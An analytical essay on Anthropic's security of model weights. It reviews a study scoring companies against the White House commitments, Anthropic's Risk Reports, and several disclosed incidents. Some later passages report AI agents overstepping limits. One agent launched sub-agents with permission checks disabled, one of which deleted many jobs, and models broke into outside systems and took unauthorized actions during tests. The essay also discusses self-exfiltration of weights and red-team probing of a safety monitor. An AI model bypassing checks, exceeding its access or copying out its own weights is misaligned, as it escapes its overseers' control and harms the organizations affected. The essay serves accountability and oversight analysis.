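Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents, as of December 31, 2024, showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, so that companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish.

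Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 75.6% of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording.

Anthropic did well overall, with 24 points out of 30. Only OpenAI did better, with 25, and the average company got 16. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. These are the scores for it:

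| Company | Secure environment for weights | Insider threat program | Access limited to those who need it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 3 of 3 |
| Ten other companies | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |

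Palantir got its three points because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. Those points explain why the version that Wang and colleagues published at the AIES conference on AI and ethics gives the average score for weight security as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The other companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 16.7%, and Palantir's three raise the total to 11, or 22.9%. The lower figure is better because Palantir's points aren't evidence that it secured any weights. It also matches the paper's count of eleven companies with a score of zero, which includes Palantir.

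### What Anthropic's two points mean

The researchers gave Anthropic the point for a secure environment because it had said it was implementing two-party control, secure software standards and other practices to protect weights. That was a little generous, since their criterion was that a company implements such controls, and Anthropic had described work in progress.

Anthropic got the point for insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy included an insider risk program among the ASL-2 requirements. No other company got this point on the evidence. But the pledge calls for a "robust" program to detect insider threats, and outsiders can't tell from a line in a policy whether it is robust.

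Anthropic missed the third point because it discussed access management in the policy but did not specify that it restricted access to weights. The researchers were just as strict with Cohere, which said that only employees who needed its cloud infrastructure for their role could access it. They decided that securing cloud infrastructure was not the same as securing weights.

Anthropic would probably get all three points today, because in May 2025, five months after the cutoff, it published a description of two-party control over weights that is close enough to the researchers' criterion. That publication alone would raise its score from 67% to 100%, whether or not its controls had changed since 2024. Similarly, OpenAI could have had an excellent insider program in 2024 and still scored zero for it by not disclosing it.

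So the study is good evidence about what companies disclose but weak evidence about how secure they are. Wang and colleagues accept some secrecy, but they point out that for each of the three questions, at least one company had public evidence, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves. This is convincing for basic facts, such as whether an insider program exists, but less convincing for the details that would show whether the program works.

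The researchers also praised Anthropic's web page on its voluntary commitments as an example for other companies, because it shows how Anthropic thinks its actions match its promises. That praise seems too generous when it comes to weights, because the page's security sections don't cite the White House pledge.

Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review made an earlier check in July 2024, a year after the pledge, by asking the seven original signers what they had done. Wang and colleagues report that all but Inflection replied, and that outside researchers commented on the results. Heikkilä found progress on technical measures such as watermarking and adversarial testing, but less on sharing information and reporting publicly. Company replies can't show much about weight security, and these came ten months before ASL-3.

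More scorecards of this kind would probably not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues discuss several others, including AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and observe that all are limited by how little companies reveal about their internal practices.

### What Anthropic reveals in its Risk Reports

Anthropic has revealed more since the study's cutoff. The appendix on weight security in its February *Risk Report* (2026) takes up about two of 104 pages. It covers six categories of attack: compromised employee devices, supply chain attacks, physical attacks, compromised cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (gaining more access than an account should have) and exfiltration. It also lists ten notable controls.

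None of the ten listed controls is mainly about the physical security of servers, even though physical attacks are one of the six categories. The list isn't complete, so Anthropic may well have such controls. But the dispute over cloud providers centered on physical access, and the February report doesn't help resolve it.

Anthropic also words its claims cautiously, saying that it "attempts to implement" several layers of defense and has "attempted to broadly align" its program with common security certifications. It redacted part of the description of two-party control and an entire appendix, including the title, from the public version. Anthropic says it did this for public safety.

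A change to the Responsible Scaling Policy has made Anthropic's security harder to check. Earlier versions defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 by broad goals and specific lists of required controls. By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the lists as "overly rigid" and kept the goals. Anthropic had a reasonable case, because a fixed list can push a company toward the wrong work. But an auditor can check a list item by item, whereas finding out whether Anthropic is "highly protected against most attackers" requires attacking it or at least studying its systems closely.

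In April, Anthropic published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, where it disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but said they reflected a standard of rigor that would be "insufficient for more capable future models". This admission is one of the more informative things Anthropic has published about its security, because a company has little reason to make one up.

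Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers events up to July 15, has its own section on weight security. According to ai.rud.is, the ten controls are the same as in February, and Anthropic gives three reasons to expect protecting weights to become harder:

- Anthropic is using more computing power from more providers, and some of them have less mature security than others.
- AI capabilities are improving faster than defenses, so determined attackers may get ahead of what Anthropic can reliably stop.
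- Anthropic is making it harder to exploit its models in other ways, such as by training a rival model on Claude's answers, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

If Anthropic is right, the same ten controls could offer less protection each year. Anthropic may have strengthened some of them between the two reports, but the public can't tell because the caveats are redacted.

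A theft could also do more harm now than before. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking abilities, while Fable 5 is more widely available. But according to ai.rud.is, the two models have identical weights, and Fable 5 differs in having broader filters to block dangerous requests. So someone who stole Fable 5's weights would get the restricted model without the filters.

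Anthropic also has a model that it doesn't plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Outsiders can't test Model 2's behavior as they can with a model on sale, so they depend on Anthropic for nearly all information about it, including how well the company guards the weights.

### Who has reviewed the reports?

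Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time. Anthropic did include a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, and its review covered the chapter on misalignment (AI models acting against their developers' intentions).

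Mowshowitz found the August report encouraging overall, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it could have withheld. His main doubt about weights was self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. Anthropic argued that it would probably catch a model attempting this. Mowshowitz was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models, and he thought it had been too quick to assume it could limit the damage afterward.

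Some outsiders have tested a related safeguard, an AI supervisor that watches Anthropic's internal coding agents for harmful actions. In the February report, Anthropic said the supervisor caught all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK government's AI Security Institute and 98% of 46 attacks from researchers working with the evaluation group Apollo Research. It caught 91% of 187 subtler attacks that Anthropic had generated itself.

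Those good figures came from tests whose attacks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can study a monitor and look for ways around it. In February and March, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the staff member found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had patched only some of them by the August report.

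This work concerned AI agents rather than human thieves, and monitoring is only one layer of defense, so it wasn't an audit of weight security. But it suggests what an outside test of the controls on weights might add, because in three weeks one person found problems that had gone undetected despite high scores on prepared attacks.

### Incidents, and how Anthropic found out

Anthropic's known incidents provide more evidence about detection than about theft. Anthropic quickly shut out the contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but by then they had been able to reach the model for about two weeks. They had access through a contractor's system rather than Anthropic's regular service for customers. Because they hadn't copied any weights, Anthropic could still cut them off.

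In a much longer lapse, from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't run on traffic from contractors who rate Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the August report. The setting that turned the filters off also turned off logging of what they would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is, and about 50,000 people had access. When Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

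This incident did not involve weights either, but it is still relevant. The filters belong to the half of ASL-3 that guards against misuse, and the gap opened in the same month that Anthropic announced ASL-3. For eleven months, Anthropic did not realize that a safeguard it had publicly described was missing from all of this contractor traffic. Its descriptions of weight security could contain similar mistakes, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

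In another case from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered this from the missing jobs rather than from a monitoring alert. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

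The damage described was deleted work, not copied weights. It is still probably the most worrying incident for the pledge's duty to detect insider threats, because an agent with an employee's access is a kind of insider, and copied files would be harder to notice than deleted ones. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely block the permission bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

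Leaks of documents about a model can be mistaken for weight theft. In March 2026, unpublished documents about Mythos leaked. Curry (2026) reported in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* that Anthropic had called the model its most capable yet in these documents. Anthropic said they were early drafts of material it was considering for publication. The leak was embarrassing for a company that promises to guard unreleased models, but the pledge is about weights, and nobody can run a model from a draft announcement.

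In the summer, Claude models broke into other organizations' computers during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which a misconfigured test environment gave models internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions against real targets. These were failures to contain what models do, which is a different problem from someone copying their weights.

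They still matter for weight security in two ways. First, a model that can break into other companies' systems might help someone break into Anthropic's. Second, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic found the three intrusions it reported only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its tests. He took this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving in other ways.

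### Would anyone know if the weights were stolen?

None of these incidents shows that anyone has stolen Claude's weights. But even a public record with no incidents would be weak evidence that nobody has. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so Anthropic might not notice a theft, or might not disclose one while investigating it.

Hearing of no theft is stronger evidence that none happened if thefts usually become public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a thief has the weights. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate to about 1% if thefts become public 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if they become public 30% of the time.

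The chance that a theft would become known depends on the thief. A criminal group trying to sell the weights would have to tell potential buyers, one of whom might talk, but an intelligence service could use them for years without telling anyone. A lack of reported thefts is therefore least reassuring about state attackers that specifically target Anthropic, which ASL-3 doesn't aim to stop.
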